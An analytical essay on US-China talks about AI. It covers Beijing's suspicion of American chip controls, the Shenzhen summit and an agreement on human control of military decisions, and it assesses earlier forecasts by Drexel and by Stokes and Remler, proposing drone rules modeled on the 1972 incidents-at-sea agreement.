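Beijing has welcomed the official dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But Chinese officials have long suspected that the United States wants China's help with safety while trying to hold China back. They brought up American restrictions in Geneva in 2024, and the foreign ministry's response to Amodei's appeal in September 2026 reflected the same suspicion. Fu argued in Paris in 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were making it harder to manage AI's risks together.

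Events around the Shenzhen meeting gave Chinese officials more reason to conclude that Washington wants to cooperate only where doing so preserves the American lead. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in data centers abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Afterward, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

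Bessent replied that the agreement on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Rivals can share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, but the rule may be harder for China to follow than it looks. As Probasco and colleagues found, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) hopes AI will make up for weak officers, so it gives up more by keeping those officers involved. That may be one reason the Chinese account was vaguer.

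Beijing has its own interest in making this complaint, because Washington will face more pressure to lift chip controls if Beijing can persuade others that the controls prevent cooperation on safety. China is also competing, not just reacting to the United States. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a license, because China is trying to develop its own chips.

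In its article, Yuyuan Tantian calls for the talks to give other countries a voice too, since AI will affect everyone. That would suit Beijing, which presents itself as a defender of developing countries, but those countries do have reason to worry that two powers will write the rules without them. Trump took the opposite position at the summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

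### Drexel's forecast and Stokes and Remler's advice

Drexel's "medium-low" rating for catastrophic risks has held up well. Nineteen months after he published it, the two governments had held one announced session on AI and agreed to a channel whose procedures nobody had made public. His explanation that Beijing would be the obstacle has held up less well, since in Shenzhen Xi asked for more coordination on safety and Trump rejected strong rules. But Xi's request committed him to very little, and China has not shown that it would accept inspections or tell the truth about an accident.

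Drexel's "low" rating for norms of armed conflict now looks somewhat too pessimistic, because the most specific agreement either government has described is about military decisions. If Beijing confirms Bessent's account, he will have underestimated what the leaders were willing to say, though their statements would still be a long way from changing how either military operates.

In 2026, Stokes and Remler urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI. They were right that he could do so without giving up American advantages. Trump tightened chip controls, Xi still met him, and Bessent returned with an agreement that limited no technology. They also claimed that talking would make accidents less dangerous, but there is no evidence for that yet.

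That would take more practical work between the two militaries. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea that set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and their navies met every year to discuss violations. American and Chinese officers could do something similar for drones, agreeing on how a drone should signal, how close it may come to a ship, and whom to call after a collision. Trade officials are badly placed to write such rules, and the PLA would have to keep attending the meetings when the two governments were quarreling over Taiwan, which Xi warned Trump about again in Shenzhen.

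The talks so far support only part of the premise behind Drexel's case for an American lead. China has been willing to make general commitments and set up communication channels, though it has broken off other talks before. Nobody knows whether it would accept limits on the pace of AI or compulsory testing for loss of control, because the Trump administration has not publicly offered either and does not want such limits on American companies.
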